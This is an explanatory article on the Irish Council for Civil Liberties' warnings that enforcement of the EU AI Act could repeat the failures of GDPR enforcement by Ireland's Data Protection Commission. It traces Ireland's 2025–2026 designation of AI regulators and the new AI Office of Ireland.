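# The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' warnings that EU AI Act enforcement would repeat the failures of the GDPR

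## The GDPR enforcement record behind the warnings

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) is a human rights organisation in Dublin. Since a letter of February 2022, it has warned that the EU's AI Act could be enforced as poorly as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by regulators who have strong legal powers but lack the staff, expertise or will to use them. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. ICCL bases its argument on how regulators have enforced the GDPR, above all in Ireland.

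The warnings come mainly from two people at ICCL Enforce, the organisation's unit for enforcing technology law. Johnny Ryan wrote or co-wrote its reports on the GDPR. He was previously chief policy and industry relations officer at Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, according to TechCentral.ie's *Data Protection Commissioner fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. Kris Shrishak, a technologist, works on the AI Act. Neither is a neutral observer of the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), because ICCL took it to the Irish High Court, alleging that it had failed to protect people against a data breach in Google's "real-time bidding" system for online advertising.

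### The one-stop shop

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with one regulator, called the lead authority. This is the regulator of the country where the company has its main EU establishment, usually its European headquarters. An Austrian who objects to something Facebook does can still complain to the Austrian regulator, but that regulator passes the complaint to its Irish counterpart, because Facebook's owner, Meta, has its European headquarters in Dublin.

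The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If it accepts their objections, it revises the draft. If it does not, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the heads of the national regulators. The board votes, and the lead authority must carry out the result even if it contradicts the draft, as ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023) explains.

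*5 years* (Ryan, 2023) argued that no other regulator can intervene until the lead regulator has issued a draft decision. That is slightly too strong, since the GDPR has an urgency procedure that lets another regulator impose measures on its own territory for up to three months, though it cannot finish the case.

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so cross-border cases against them went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). According to its *DPC statistical report on OSS cross border complaints* (2022), the DPC had received 1,150 valid cross-border complaints by the end of 2021 and was the lead authority for 969 of them. People had lodged 588 of those with a regulator in another country.

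### What ICCL counted

In *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (September 2021), Ryan and a colleague, Alan Toner, tried to measure how well this arrangement was working. They took the number of cross-border cases that each regulator was leading in May 2021 from an EDPB overview, and used freedom of information requests to find out how many draft decisions each had sent out in the three years since the GDPR began to apply. Ireland was leading 164 cases and had sent four drafts, which left 160 cases, or 98%, without one. The press reported the 98% as the share of Big Tech cases that Ireland had failed to resolve. Spain's regulator had sent 41 drafts on a smaller budget, €15.8 million against Ireland's €19.1 million.

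The same report's count of technology specialists matters more for the later argument about AI. Ryan and Toner asked data protection authorities across the EU how many they employed, excluding IT support. The total was 293 in a workforce of 3,014, or 9.7%. Only five member states had more than ten.

The DPC called the statistics "inaccurate". In IT Pro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*, its deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said that other regulators had sent Ireland more than 1,200 cross-border complaints and that the DPC had resolved over 600. The Irish parliament's justice committee used the disputed figures in its own GDPR report, and the DPC later wrote to the committee to point out "a number of inaccuracies". The committee stood by its work, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data protection watchdog in dispute with Dáil committee over 'inaccurate data'*.

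The two sides were counting different things. A complaint is one person's grievance, while a case may cover several complaints, or none if the regulator opens it on its own initiative. By the end of 2021, the DPC had concluded 634 cross-border complaints as lead authority, 544 of them (86%) by "amicable resolution". In that process the company and the complainant settle, Irish law treats the complaint as withdrawn, and no draft decision follows. ICCL argued in a letter to the committee, *Application of the GDPR and meeting with LIBE Committee* (2022), that these settled complaints do not appear in the EU's case figures.

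If that is right, the 98% measures how rarely the DPC reached a draft decision and is a poor guide to how many complainants got an answer. For very large companies, draft decisions are arguably the better measure, because a settlement with one user leaves the practice in place for everyone else. ICCL pointed out that 86% of the cross-border complaints the DPC had handled concerned the same ten companies, and that EDPB guidelines advise against settling where further violations are likely. It also conceded that the EU's case data are rough and may include inactive cases. The comparison with Spain looks weaker. Spain's 41 draft decisions to the DPC's four mean little without knowing how demanding the cases were, and Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland.

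By 2023 Ireland had issued some of its big draft decisions, and ICCL shifted its focus from how many there were to how other regulators judged them. For his five-year report, Ryan compared the EDPB's register of final decisions with its list of binding decisions, excluded amicable resolutions, and calculated how often the board had overruled each country. For Ireland the figure was 75%, or six decisions out of eight. The EDPB later recategorised one decision, and the corrected page for the report, ICCL's *5 years* (2023), gives 67%, which is consistent with six out of nine. Because one case moved the percentage by eight points, the raw count is firmer evidence. The board had overruled only one other country, in one case, and every time it overruled Ireland it wanted tougher measures.

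Enforcement was also mild in the EU as a whole. Of 160 measures in cross-border cases by late 2022, 63% were reprimands. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) counts 50 compliance orders, which force a company to change what it does with data, and 29 fines. (The three figures add up to more than 160, presumably because one decision can carry several measures.)

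In 2021, Ryan and Toner called the data protection authorities underfunded, but in the 2023 report Ryan concluded that lack of funding did not appear to be the main cause of the enforcement failures. The authorities' combined budget had doubled since 2016 to €337.6 million, and Ireland's was among the five largest. A government could therefore fund its AI regulator properly and still see enforcement fail as it did in Ireland.

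### The Meta fine

On 22 May 2023 the DPC announced a €1.2 billion fine against Meta, the largest under the GDPR up to then, for sending European users' data to the United States. That evening an interviewer on Irish television put ICCL's figures to Helen Dixon, then the Data Protection Commissioner. According to ICCL, Dixon rejected the report, did not accept the word "overruled", and said of the 75% figure, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic".

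Ryan argued that the fine did not answer the criticism, in *Don't be fooled by Meta's fine for data breaches*, an article published on Almendron and in the press. He said in The Irish Times' *Have EU laws to protect our privacy online worked?* (2023) that the news was "not Ireland being tough, but rather Europe losing patience". The record supports him on who wanted the fine. The DPC's draft decision did not include one. The DPC had told the other regulators that a fine would have no "meaningful dissuasive effect", according to an opinion piece in The Irish Times (2023), and the EDPB then compelled it to impose one.

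The episode shows that the one-stop shop can make a reluctant lead authority act, but only once there is a draft decision. In May 2024 ICCL reviewed the cases in the DPC's annual report for 2023. Its *Irish Big Tech enforcement in 2023* (2024) records that the board had ordered stronger action on WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok, and that more than half of the Big Tech decisions finding an infringement had taken over four years. ICCL noted that new commissioners had taken over in February 2024, but left open whether they would be faster.

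### The DPC's defence

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) points first to its fines, which totalled €4.04 billion between May 2018 and the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They include a €530 million fine against TikTok in 2025 for transferring users' data to China. By the end of 2025, the DPC had 295 staff, a budget of €29.12 million, and three commissioners, up from one, an increase ICCL had requested in 2021. In September 2026, it fined Google €403 million over location tracking after an inquiry that lasted six years, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026).

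These numbers are large, but they partly reflect other regulators' decisions. The Meta fine that the DPC did not want to impose makes up more than a quarter of the total amount it has levied in fines.

The DPC's second argument is that its work inevitably attracts attention because Ireland has so many technology companies and the investigations are so complex and high-stakes. An opinion piece in The Irish Times (January 2023), which reports this defence, adds that six of the board's seven interventions up to then had involved Ireland, and that no other regulator sided with Dublin in the Meta cases just decided. The concentration of companies can explain why Ireland has more disputes than Portugal, but it does much less to explain why Ireland had no support from regulators who looked at the same facts.

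Companies have paid hardly any of the fines imposed by the Data Protection Commission. The regulator's *Fines*, a running table of every penalty, shows that it had collected about €20 million of €4.04 billion, or 0.5%, by April 2026. A single €17 million fine against Meta makes up around 85% of the amount collected. Twitter is the only other large technology company to have paid, and it paid €450,000. By September 2026 the total levied had reached about €4.5 billion and the amount paid was still barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

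Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the DPC cannot collect while an appeal is running. In January 2026, the DPC said that most of the unpaid fines were under appeal, that many of them depended on a WhatsApp case before the EU's Court of Justice, and that it considered none uncollectable, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The 0.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the regulator is lenient. It is much better evidence that a fine can take years to cost a company anything, however tough the regulator is. Any law whose penalties go through the same courts could have the same problem.

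The most useful outside evidence on resources comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). *GDPR in Practice* (Riehle, 2024) describes how the agency interviewed 70 representatives of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reports that most authorities face a growing workload without enough people or money to carry out their mandates in full. According to a summary under the same title by the Centre for Peace Studies, a Croatian civil society organisation, FRA named the AI Act among the new EU laws when it made this point. The interviewees were regulators, who have an interest in saying they need more money, but there were many of them and they agreed. Their answers support ICCL's concern about staffing across Europe, but do not establish what went wrong in Ireland, where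 the budget was already among the largest.

### New procedural rules for the GDPR

In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. ICCL called the plan flawed and drafted its own amendments. The EU's Official Journal published the final text, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*.

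The new regulation on cross-border GDPR complaints gives every country the same test for whether a complaint is admissible, and it gives complainants and companies a right to be heard and to see preliminary findings. It also sets deadlines of 15 months for an ordinary investigation and 12 for a simple one, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. The DPC's Google inquiry took six years, so a 15-month limit would be a very big change. But regulators can extend the limit in complex cases, and the DPC has always said in its defence that its cases are complex.

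The rules will not help with the backlog either, because they cover only cases lodged or opened after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*. They also leave the one-stop shop in place, so Ireland will still lead cross-border cases against Google and Meta.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation. The next tier is high-risk systems, which include some of those that employers use in hiring, schools use to assess students and banks use for credit scoring. Companies may sell these only if they meet strict requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight. A third group is subject to transparency rules. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI systems face few or no new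 obligations. General-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT, have separate rules.

Several kinds of authority share the supervision:

- Market surveillance authorities are national regulators that check AI systems on the market. They can investigate, order changes and impose penalties. A country may have one or many.
- Notifying authorities, also national, approve and monitor the organisations that certify some high-risk systems.
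- Fundamental rights bodies are existing public bodies, such as an ombudsman or equality commission, to which Article 77 gives extra powers. They can demand the documentation that the Act requires companies to keep and can ask a market surveillance authority to test a system. The DPC is one of nine in Ireland, according to Mondaq's *DPC publishes annual report for 2024*.
- The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself, through a department called the EU AI Office.

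The original timetable spread the rules over two and a half years. The EU has since postponed key high-risk rules.

| Date | What the Act originally scheduled |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on prohibited practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models begin; member states must have named their authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
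| 2 August 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

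## The warnings of 2022 to 2024 and how far the GDPR comparison holds

### The February 2022 letter

Shrishak and Ryan set out the comparison with the GDPR in a letter to the European Commission on 15 February 2022, ten months after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022) is about "ex-post" enforcement, meaning the checks that regulators make once a product is on the market. The Commission planned to let most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products before selling them, and argued that this could work if strong ex-post enforcement followed. Shrishak and Ryan replied that the proposal contained no strong ex-post enforcement. They saw four problems:

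- AI systems are opaque. The Commission had conceded in 2021 that this would make enforcement hard, so it was unclear how a market surveillance authority could investigate something like manipulation or bias.
- The Commission expected the authorities to need far too few staff.
- Companies from outside the EU could go forum shopping, which means choosing a country because its regulator is lenient or under-resourced. The draft Act told them to appoint an authorised representative in the EU but let them pick the country.
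- The authorities would struggle to recruit competent experts.

Many of these problems, they wrote, repeated those of GDPR enforcement, and they cited Ryan and Toner's 2021 report on data protection authorities.

The complaint about staffing is the easiest to check. The Commission had estimated that each member state would need the equivalent of 1 to 25 full-time staff, or 27 to 675 across the 27 states. Ryan and Toner had counted 3,014 people at the EU's data protection authorities, about 112 per country. Even the Commission's highest estimate is less than a quarter of that.

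The comparison is not clear-cut, however. Data protection authorities deal with almost any organisation that holds personal data, while most AI systems face few obligations under the AI Act. The Commission also expected countries to build on existing regulators. Data protection authorities had only about 11 technology specialists per country. If every country hired 25 technical people to enforce the AI Act, the EU would have more than twice as many specialists on AI as it had on data protection, but if each hired one, it would have less than a tenth as many. The width of the Commission's range is arguably a bigger problem than its upper limit. Shrishak and Ryan offered no figure of their own.

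Data protection staffing also varied widely between countries. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a student paper published by a Stanford and Vienna law forum, cites nearly 1,200 staff at Germany's regulators and an average of 50 at the regulators in Belgium, Croatia and Romania. Germany's larger population explains only part of the gap.

Others shared the worry about recruitment. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, noted that even private companies in the EU were struggling to find workers with AI skills, and warned that regulators without such staff might make poor decisions. Brookings' 2023 commentary *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate* gives the example of Germany, where federal ministries had difficulty hiring technical staff for new data science labs and the leading master's programme in data science for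 public policy took just 20 students a year. The commentary acknowledges that there was little empirical evidence on how ready the EU was.

Enforcers also need more than technical skill. The AI Act borrows its enforcement system from product safety law, and ICCL had reservations about using that approach to protect fundamental rights. In *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) relay a similar concern from legal scholar Lilian Edwards that authorities used to thinking about product safety might take an "oversimplified view" of how AI systems work. For example, an inspector who can test a toy for lead may not know how to test a hiring tool for discrimination.

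### What the final Act included

The letter also proposed remedies, and on 1 April 2022 ICCL followed it with draft amendments. During the final negotiations, Shrishak was still urging negotiators to strengthen the regulators. In an opinion piece, he asked readers to imagine being put in charge of enforcing the new law with "scarce resources" and their hands tied.

The table compares what ICCL sought in the letter with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

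| What ICCL sought | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Formal complaints by individuals and organisations | Yes. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority |
| Deadlines for handling complaints, and standing for complainants | No. Authorities must take complaints into account, under procedures they set themselves |
| A right to take AI operators to court | Mostly no. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and certain consumer organisations can bring collective actions |
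| Unannounced and remote inspections | Yes, under Article 74 |
| Expert support at EU level | Yes. A scientific panel can advise national authorities |
| Enough staff | Article 70 requires adequate resources but sets no minimum |
| Public registration of all AI systems | Partly. The duty covers most high-risk uses, and systems whose providers claim an exemption from the high-risk category |
| Reports of near-misses as well as serious incidents | No |

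ICCL should not be credited with the changes it asked for and got. European data protection authorities had pointed out the missing complaints procedure in June 2021, eight months before ICCL's letter, as ICCL itself noted. Brookings traces the right to complain to the Council's draft of the Act. It traces the right to an explanation and the unannounced and remote inspections to the European Parliament's draft. Parliament had also wanted to let people go to court if a regulator left their complaint unresolved, but the final Act does not include that.

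This omission matters for the comparison because complainants have stronger rights under the GDPR than under the AI Act. The GDPR lets them take a data protection authority to court if it does not handle their complaint or does not update them within three months. Under the AI Act they would have to rely on whatever remedies national law offers. ICCL had modelled its requests on the GDPR's complaint and court provisions, so it evidently thought these worth copying even though GDPR enforcement had gone badly. They may not have achieved much, however. Brookings doubted that individual complaints could contribute much to enforcement, since people often do not know that an AI system has harmed them and non-profit organisations can support only a few cases.

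Article 86 gives people a limited right to an explanation. If an employer turns someone down partly because of a high-risk AI system's output, that person can ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right does not oblige anyone to change the decision.

ICCL got most of what it wanted on inspections, but it had probably overstated the problem. Shrishak and Ryan called the authorities' powers in the draft much weaker than those in the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which include entering premises and reverse-engineering products. According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, the Commission's proposal already relied on that regulation, so the authorities would arguably have had these powers anyway. The final Act adds that they can inspect and reverse-engineer AI systems "remotely, as appropriate" but, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou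 point out, does not explain what that means.

The Act also addresses the problem of opaque systems. Providers of high-risk systems must give authorities full access to their documentation and to their training and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary. Authorities can also ask for source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. These powers are substantial, but only a well-staffed authority could use them, because its staff would have to understand the data and the code.

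Article 70 of the AI Act requires each country to give its authorities adequate money, people and equipment, including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. The GDPR also obliges countries to give their regulators the resources they need, yet in a 2022 European Data Protection Board report, which Zhou cites, 77% of data protection authorities said their budgets were insufficient. The AI Act adds a duty to report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' resources and whether they are adequate, which should at least make a shortage easier to see.

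The scientific panel comes close to the "expert enforcement support capacity" that ICCL suggested in 2022. The Commission selects the panel's members, who advise the EU AI Office and help national authorities on request (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). By September 2024, ICCL was worried about who would sit on the panel and asked the Commission to scrutinise candidates, because AI companies had invested heavily in academic research and could use it to influence regulators indirectly.

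### The July 2024 submission

Once the Act was final, each country had to decide who would enforce it. The Irish government held a public consultation, and in July 2024 Shrishak replied for ICCL Enforce. He began by arguing that Ireland was losing credibility as the EU's main technology regulator because of its "lethargic enforcement" of the GDPR, and that the AI Act was a chance to change that.

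ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024) recommended dividing supervision between sector regulators and a central body. Existing product regulators would supervise AI in the products they already covered, and a financial regulator would supervise AI in financial services. A central body "such as the Data Protection Commission" would handle prohibited practices and most other high-risk uses. It would also employ technical experts whom the other authorities could call on.

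Much of this follows the Act's defaults. Article 74 assigns oversight of AI in many regulated products to the existing product regulators, and of AI in financial services to financial regulators, unless a country decides otherwise. It also reserves oversight of some sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, for data protection authorities or equally independent bodies. The main choice left was who would oversee the other uses, including hiring and education.

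It is surprising that the ICCL suggested the DPC for that role, since it had taken the DPC to court for failing to act. Shrishak did not explain the suggestion, but he wrote that the new authorities should have an "investigative and sceptical" culture and that a soft-touch regulator would fail. There is a case for the DPC, since it knows the companies and has experience with fundamental rights that most product regulators lack. But Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou question whether data protection authorities, which already struggle to keep up with their work, could take on the AI Act without considerably more resources.

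Two further recommendations were about protecting expertise once a country has it. ICCL wanted a pool of independent technical, legal and fundamental rights experts with no conflicts of interest. It also wanted a separate unit to run Ireland's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, so that the sandbox would not take staff away from enforcement. Zhou reports that European officials and privacy specialists commonly criticise lead authorities under the GDPR for preferring to advise companies rather than investigate them. Running a sandbox is also advisory work, and a small authority could easily spend most of its few experts' time on it.

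### A cross-border case under both laws

How far forum shopping carries over from the GDPR depends on which regulator can act against a company. Suppose that a Canadian company runs a recruitment platform that ranks job applicants, and that the ranking unfairly marks down older people in country B. The company has a representative in country A and no other presence in the EU. (Recruitment systems are high-risk, and the example assumes that the postponed rules for them already apply.)

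Under the GDPR, an applicant in country B could complain about how the platform used their data, and country B's regulator could handle the case itself. The GDPR also requires many non-EU companies to appoint a representative, but a representative does not count as an establishment, so the one-stop shop does not apply and country A has no lead role.

That changes if the company opens a European headquarters in country A, as Google and Meta did in Ireland. Country B's regulator must then pass the case to country A's. The GDPR sets no deadline for a draft decision until the new procedural rules apply in 2027. If other regulators object to the draft within four weeks, the European Data Protection Board normally has one month to settle the dispute, or two if it is complex, plus two weeks if it cannot reach a two-thirds majority. Country A's regulator then has a month to issue the final decision.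 Most of the risk of delay comes before the draft, when country B's regulator can take only temporary measures.

Under the AI Act, country B's market surveillance authority can act from the start, wherever the company has its representative or headquarters. Articles 79 and 81 set out the procedure:

1. If country B's authority has sufficient reason to think that the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. There is no deadline for this.
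2. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in country B and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the Act treats the measure as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures in their own markets.
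5. If a country objects, or the Commission believes the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides the matter within six months of the notification. If it backs country B, every member state must act against the system. If it does not, country B must withdraw its measure.

For prohibited practices, the last two periods shrink to 30 and 60 days. For some AI inside regulated products, the procedures in the product laws apply instead.

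Country A cannot delay this process. If it objects to country B's ban, the Commission decides, and the ban stays in place in the meantime. So the forum shopping described in ICCL's letter is a much weaker tactic than choosing a lenient lead authority under the GDPR. The article that Shrishak and Ryan cited requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative, but it does not give the representative's country exclusive power over those providers.

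A company that expected trouble could still gain something by appointing its representative in a country with an overstretched authority. The representative has to keep the system's documentation, and if the company will not cooperate, country B's authority may need help from country A's to get evidence. The general market surveillance regulation gives country A's authority 30 days to supply it and lets that authority refuse in justified cases. Country B may also find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets there.

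The warning about staffing applies better to the AI Act. Country B's authority may never begin an evaluation if it has one AI specialist and many products to check, and the Act sets no deadline for starting one. A weak regulator in the wrong country could leave people unprotected throughout the EU under the GDPR, but under the AI Act it mainly fails people in its own country, unless a stronger regulator elsewhere is already examining the same system.

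Scholars who compare the two laws tend to see the absence of a lead authority as a risk. Zhou argues that the AI Act is even more decentralised than the GDPR and could be more burdensome because companies and regulators have to deal with many national authorities. These authorities may also interpret the law differently. Each country can decide how to organise its authorities, and Spain planned a single market surveillance authority while Finland proposed ten. The European Parliament had wanted one main authority per country. Brookings thought this would make it easier to hire specialists and coordinate across borders, but would separate AI experts from experts in employment or education.

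Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou criticise coordination more than any other part of the design. Authorities can propose joint investigations with each other and the Commission, and member states must "facilitate coordination", but the Act gives few details of how authorities should cooperate or share information. Several authorities could each wait for another to take on an expensive case, whereas the GDPR's one-stop shop at least made clear which authority was responsible.

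Zhou and ICCL differ on what went wrong with the GDPR. Zhou blames decentralisation, which led to inconsistent decisions and slow cooperation. ICCL's figures suggest the problem was more one of concentration, since so many of the largest cases went to one regulator. Both diagnoses are partly true, but they have different implications for the AI Act, which keeps the decentralisation and removes the concentration for most AI systems. The Act fixes the GDPR's worst structural flaw if ICCL's diagnosis is right, but may be worse than the GDPR if Zhou's is.

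Even the DPC thinks the GDPR has lessons for the AI Act. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says*, its deputy commissioner Cian O'Brien said in June 2026 that guidance, cooperation between regulators and judgments from the EU's Court of Justice would be key. Those would help with the problem Zhou raises, but they do less about ICCL's complaint that a regulator may be unwilling to use its powers.

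### General-purpose AI models

The analogy is weakest for general-purpose AI models, because the European Commission alone enforces the rules for them. Some of the most powerful companies in the field, including US companies like OpenAI, therefore cannot choose a friendly national regulator for their models by putting their representative or headquarters in a particular country, which is the main route to forum shopping under the GDPR. Zhou expects central enforcement to remove inconsistency as well, since only one authority makes decisions.

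A single regulator can be consistent but slow. If the Commission is slow to act on general-purpose models, no national authority can go ahead without it. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board could overrule Ireland when other regulators objected to its draft decisions. National authorities can ask the Commission to act on general-purpose models, but they have no comparable way to overrule it.

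At the time, Shrishak criticised the rules more than the enforcer. After the political agreement of December 2023, he told the Spanish outlet elDiario that most general-purpose models would face mainly transparency obligations, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*. Stricter duties, such as reporting incidents, would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computing. He said that in practice only OpenAI's GPT-4 was then above that threshold, though the Commission could add others.

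The central rules also cover only part of what companies do with these models. If the Canadian firm builds its recruitment platform on another company's model, the Commission supervises the model and national authorities supervise the platform. An authority investigating biased rankings may then need information about the model that it can get only through the Commission. If one company makes both the model and the product, the EU AI Office can supervise the product too. According to Marcelin, the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to centralise supervision further and to have the AI Office also supervise AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, argues that the line between central and national enforcement of EU digital law is much more porous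 in practice than legal analysis usually suggests. A shortage of experts at either level could stall a case like the one against the recruitment platform.

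## Ireland's choice of AI regulators in 2025 and 2026

On 4 March 2025 the Irish government decided to divide enforcement of the AI Act among existing regulators, an approach it calls a "distributed model". It named eight public bodies, among them the Central Bank, the DPC and the railway regulator. It postponed naming the others and choosing a lead regulator to coordinate them all. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, traces these decisions.

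### The TikTok letter

The bans on prohibited practices had already applied for a month, but the government's list did not say who would enforce them. On 3 July 2025 Kris Shrishak of ICCL Enforce wrote to Peter Burke, the minister for enterprise, tourism and employment, about this gap. ICCL had material indicating that TikTok's recommender systems, which choose the videos each user sees, significantly harm children. It wanted to file a complaint, but no authority was competent to receive it, according to ICCL's *Market Surveillance Authorities for Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2025).

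Shrishak relied on two of the bans in Article 5. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The other covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. His source was a legal action against TikTok by fourteen US state attorneys general. ICCL's *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* says that TikTok's internal studies found that its system interferes with essential personal responsibilities. A company's own research is good evidence that it knew of a problem, but a regulator would still have to show that the harm meets the test in Article 5.

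Ireland had until 2 August to designate its authorities, so it was not yet late, but it had left itself little time. When a member of parliament asked later that month who would enforce the prohibitions, Burke could not say. He could name a regulator for only three of the AI Act's eight areas of high-risk use, and for all three it was the DPC. He said that arrangements for the others were "to be finalised". Ireland had little choice even about the DPC's role, because the AI Act restricts who can oversee sensitive uses such as policing and border control.

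### Nine authorities, then fourteen

On 29 July, four days before the deadline, the government published regulations designating nine market surveillance authorities. Seven have general responsibilities: the Health and Safety Authority, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Marine Survey Office, the communications, railway and health products regulators, and Burke, as minister. The Central Bank covers financial services, and the DPC covers the sensitive uses just mentioned.

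On 16 September, the government announced a list of 15 competent authorities. One of the additions was the transport minister, as a notifying authority. The other five were new market surveillance authorities: the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the Workplace Relations Commission, the utilities regulator, the National Transport Authority and the Health Service Executive, which runs the public health service. (A department official later gave the number as 13, according to Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*, apparently without counting ministers.)

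Announcing five additional regulators did not give them legal powers. The Irish law of 2026 gives its enforcement powers to authorities designated in the July 2025 regulations, and in June 2026 Lynch and Davis still described the five as awaiting an amendment to those regulations. Two of them matter a lot for the cases ICCL had in mind. Coimisiún na Meán already supervises online platforms, so it would be a natural place for complaints about TikTok. The Workplace Relations Commission hears employment disputes and would be the obvious body to examine hiring tools.

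### No extra money for the rights bodies

While the government was still choosing its regulators, ICCL asked the nine fundamental rights bodies what resources they had received for their new role under Article 77. Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers* lists all nine, including the Ombudsman for Children, the electoral commission and the Environmental Protection Agency. Seven replied. According to Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’*, none had received extra resources or any sign that they soon would, and the government had told some that it did not intend to provide more.

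The survey is small, but it covers most of the bodies concerned, and they all gave the same answer. It shows that the government had no funding plan for them at that point, but not how they would cope, because their powers did not begin until August 2026. Until December 2027, the EU's postponement frees companies from having to keep most of the documents these bodies can demand, so the government has some time to find the money. Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* reports that the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission told a parliamentary committee it would need ring-fenced funding over several years.

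### The AI Office of Ireland

In parliament in October 2025, ICCL called for the planned AI office to be independent, with its own commissioner and budget. The government published an outline of its bill in February 2026. A parliamentary committee then held hearings on four days between February and May and asked the public for comments.

The committee's work had no visible effect on the text after that. The government published the full bill, with 139 sections, on 19 June and scheduled the first main debate for 24 June. The committee's report had still not appeared by 23 June. Lynch and Davis found no published regulatory impact analysis, and they had too little time to compare other countries' systems in the detail they had planned. President Catherine Connolly signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 on 21 July, 32 days after the bill was published. Parliament passed no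 amendments, which Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) calls "somewhat unusual".

The government had reason to hurry because the AI Act required every member state to set its penalties by 2 August 2025, and Ireland was almost a year late. In the meantime, its regulators had a formal role under the Act but no Irish penalty rules to apply.

The 2026 Act creates the AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann, as a separate public body. The office coordinates the other authorities, helps them share information, supports joint investigations and gives them access to technical and legal experts. It also runs regulatory sandboxes, keeps a register of serious incidents and prohibited practices, promotes AI innovation, and acts as the contact point for the public and the European Commission. It cannot investigate or fine companies. The market surveillance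 authorities have those powers, so the office's influence depends on whether they listen to it.

The Act says that the office is independent in performing its functions, but ministers have several ways to influence it:

- The enterprise minister chooses the first chairperson and the first ordinary members of its seven-person board. The Public Appointments Service, which recruits for state bodies, recommends candidates after that. The minister can also remove members on grounds set out in the Act, such as a serious conflict of interest.
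- The board appoints the chief executive with the minister's consent, and the minister could designate the first one directly.
- The office needs approval from two ministers, for enterprise and for public expenditure, to hire staff.
- The minister can order the office in writing to follow government policy on AI.

The minister's control over staffing is arguably a bigger risk than the power to give the office orders, because a minister who wanted a weak office could keep it small. The minister must put any order before parliament, and no order can concern the adjudication of cases and fines, or the office's work in coordinating regulators, helping them cooperate and giving them access to experts. Orders can still cover functions such as promoting innovation and raising public awareness, where a government would probably expect to have a say.

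The first chief executive of the AI Office of Ireland, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council of Ireland, where he was executive director of education, innovation and artificial intelligence. He had earlier worked for the regulators of utilities and of health and social care professionals. His official biography lists no posts at a technology company. The announcement of his appointment, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), gives no budget or staff numbers for the office. The department expected the office to be operational by 2 August 2026 and promised further legislation in the autumn, partly to reflect the EU's changes to the AI Act.

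### Complaints and penalties

The 2026 Act empowers market surveillance authorities to receive complaints. This closes the gap Shrishak wrote about in 2025, at least for the authorities the government has formally designated. A complainant may still have to work out which authority is responsible.

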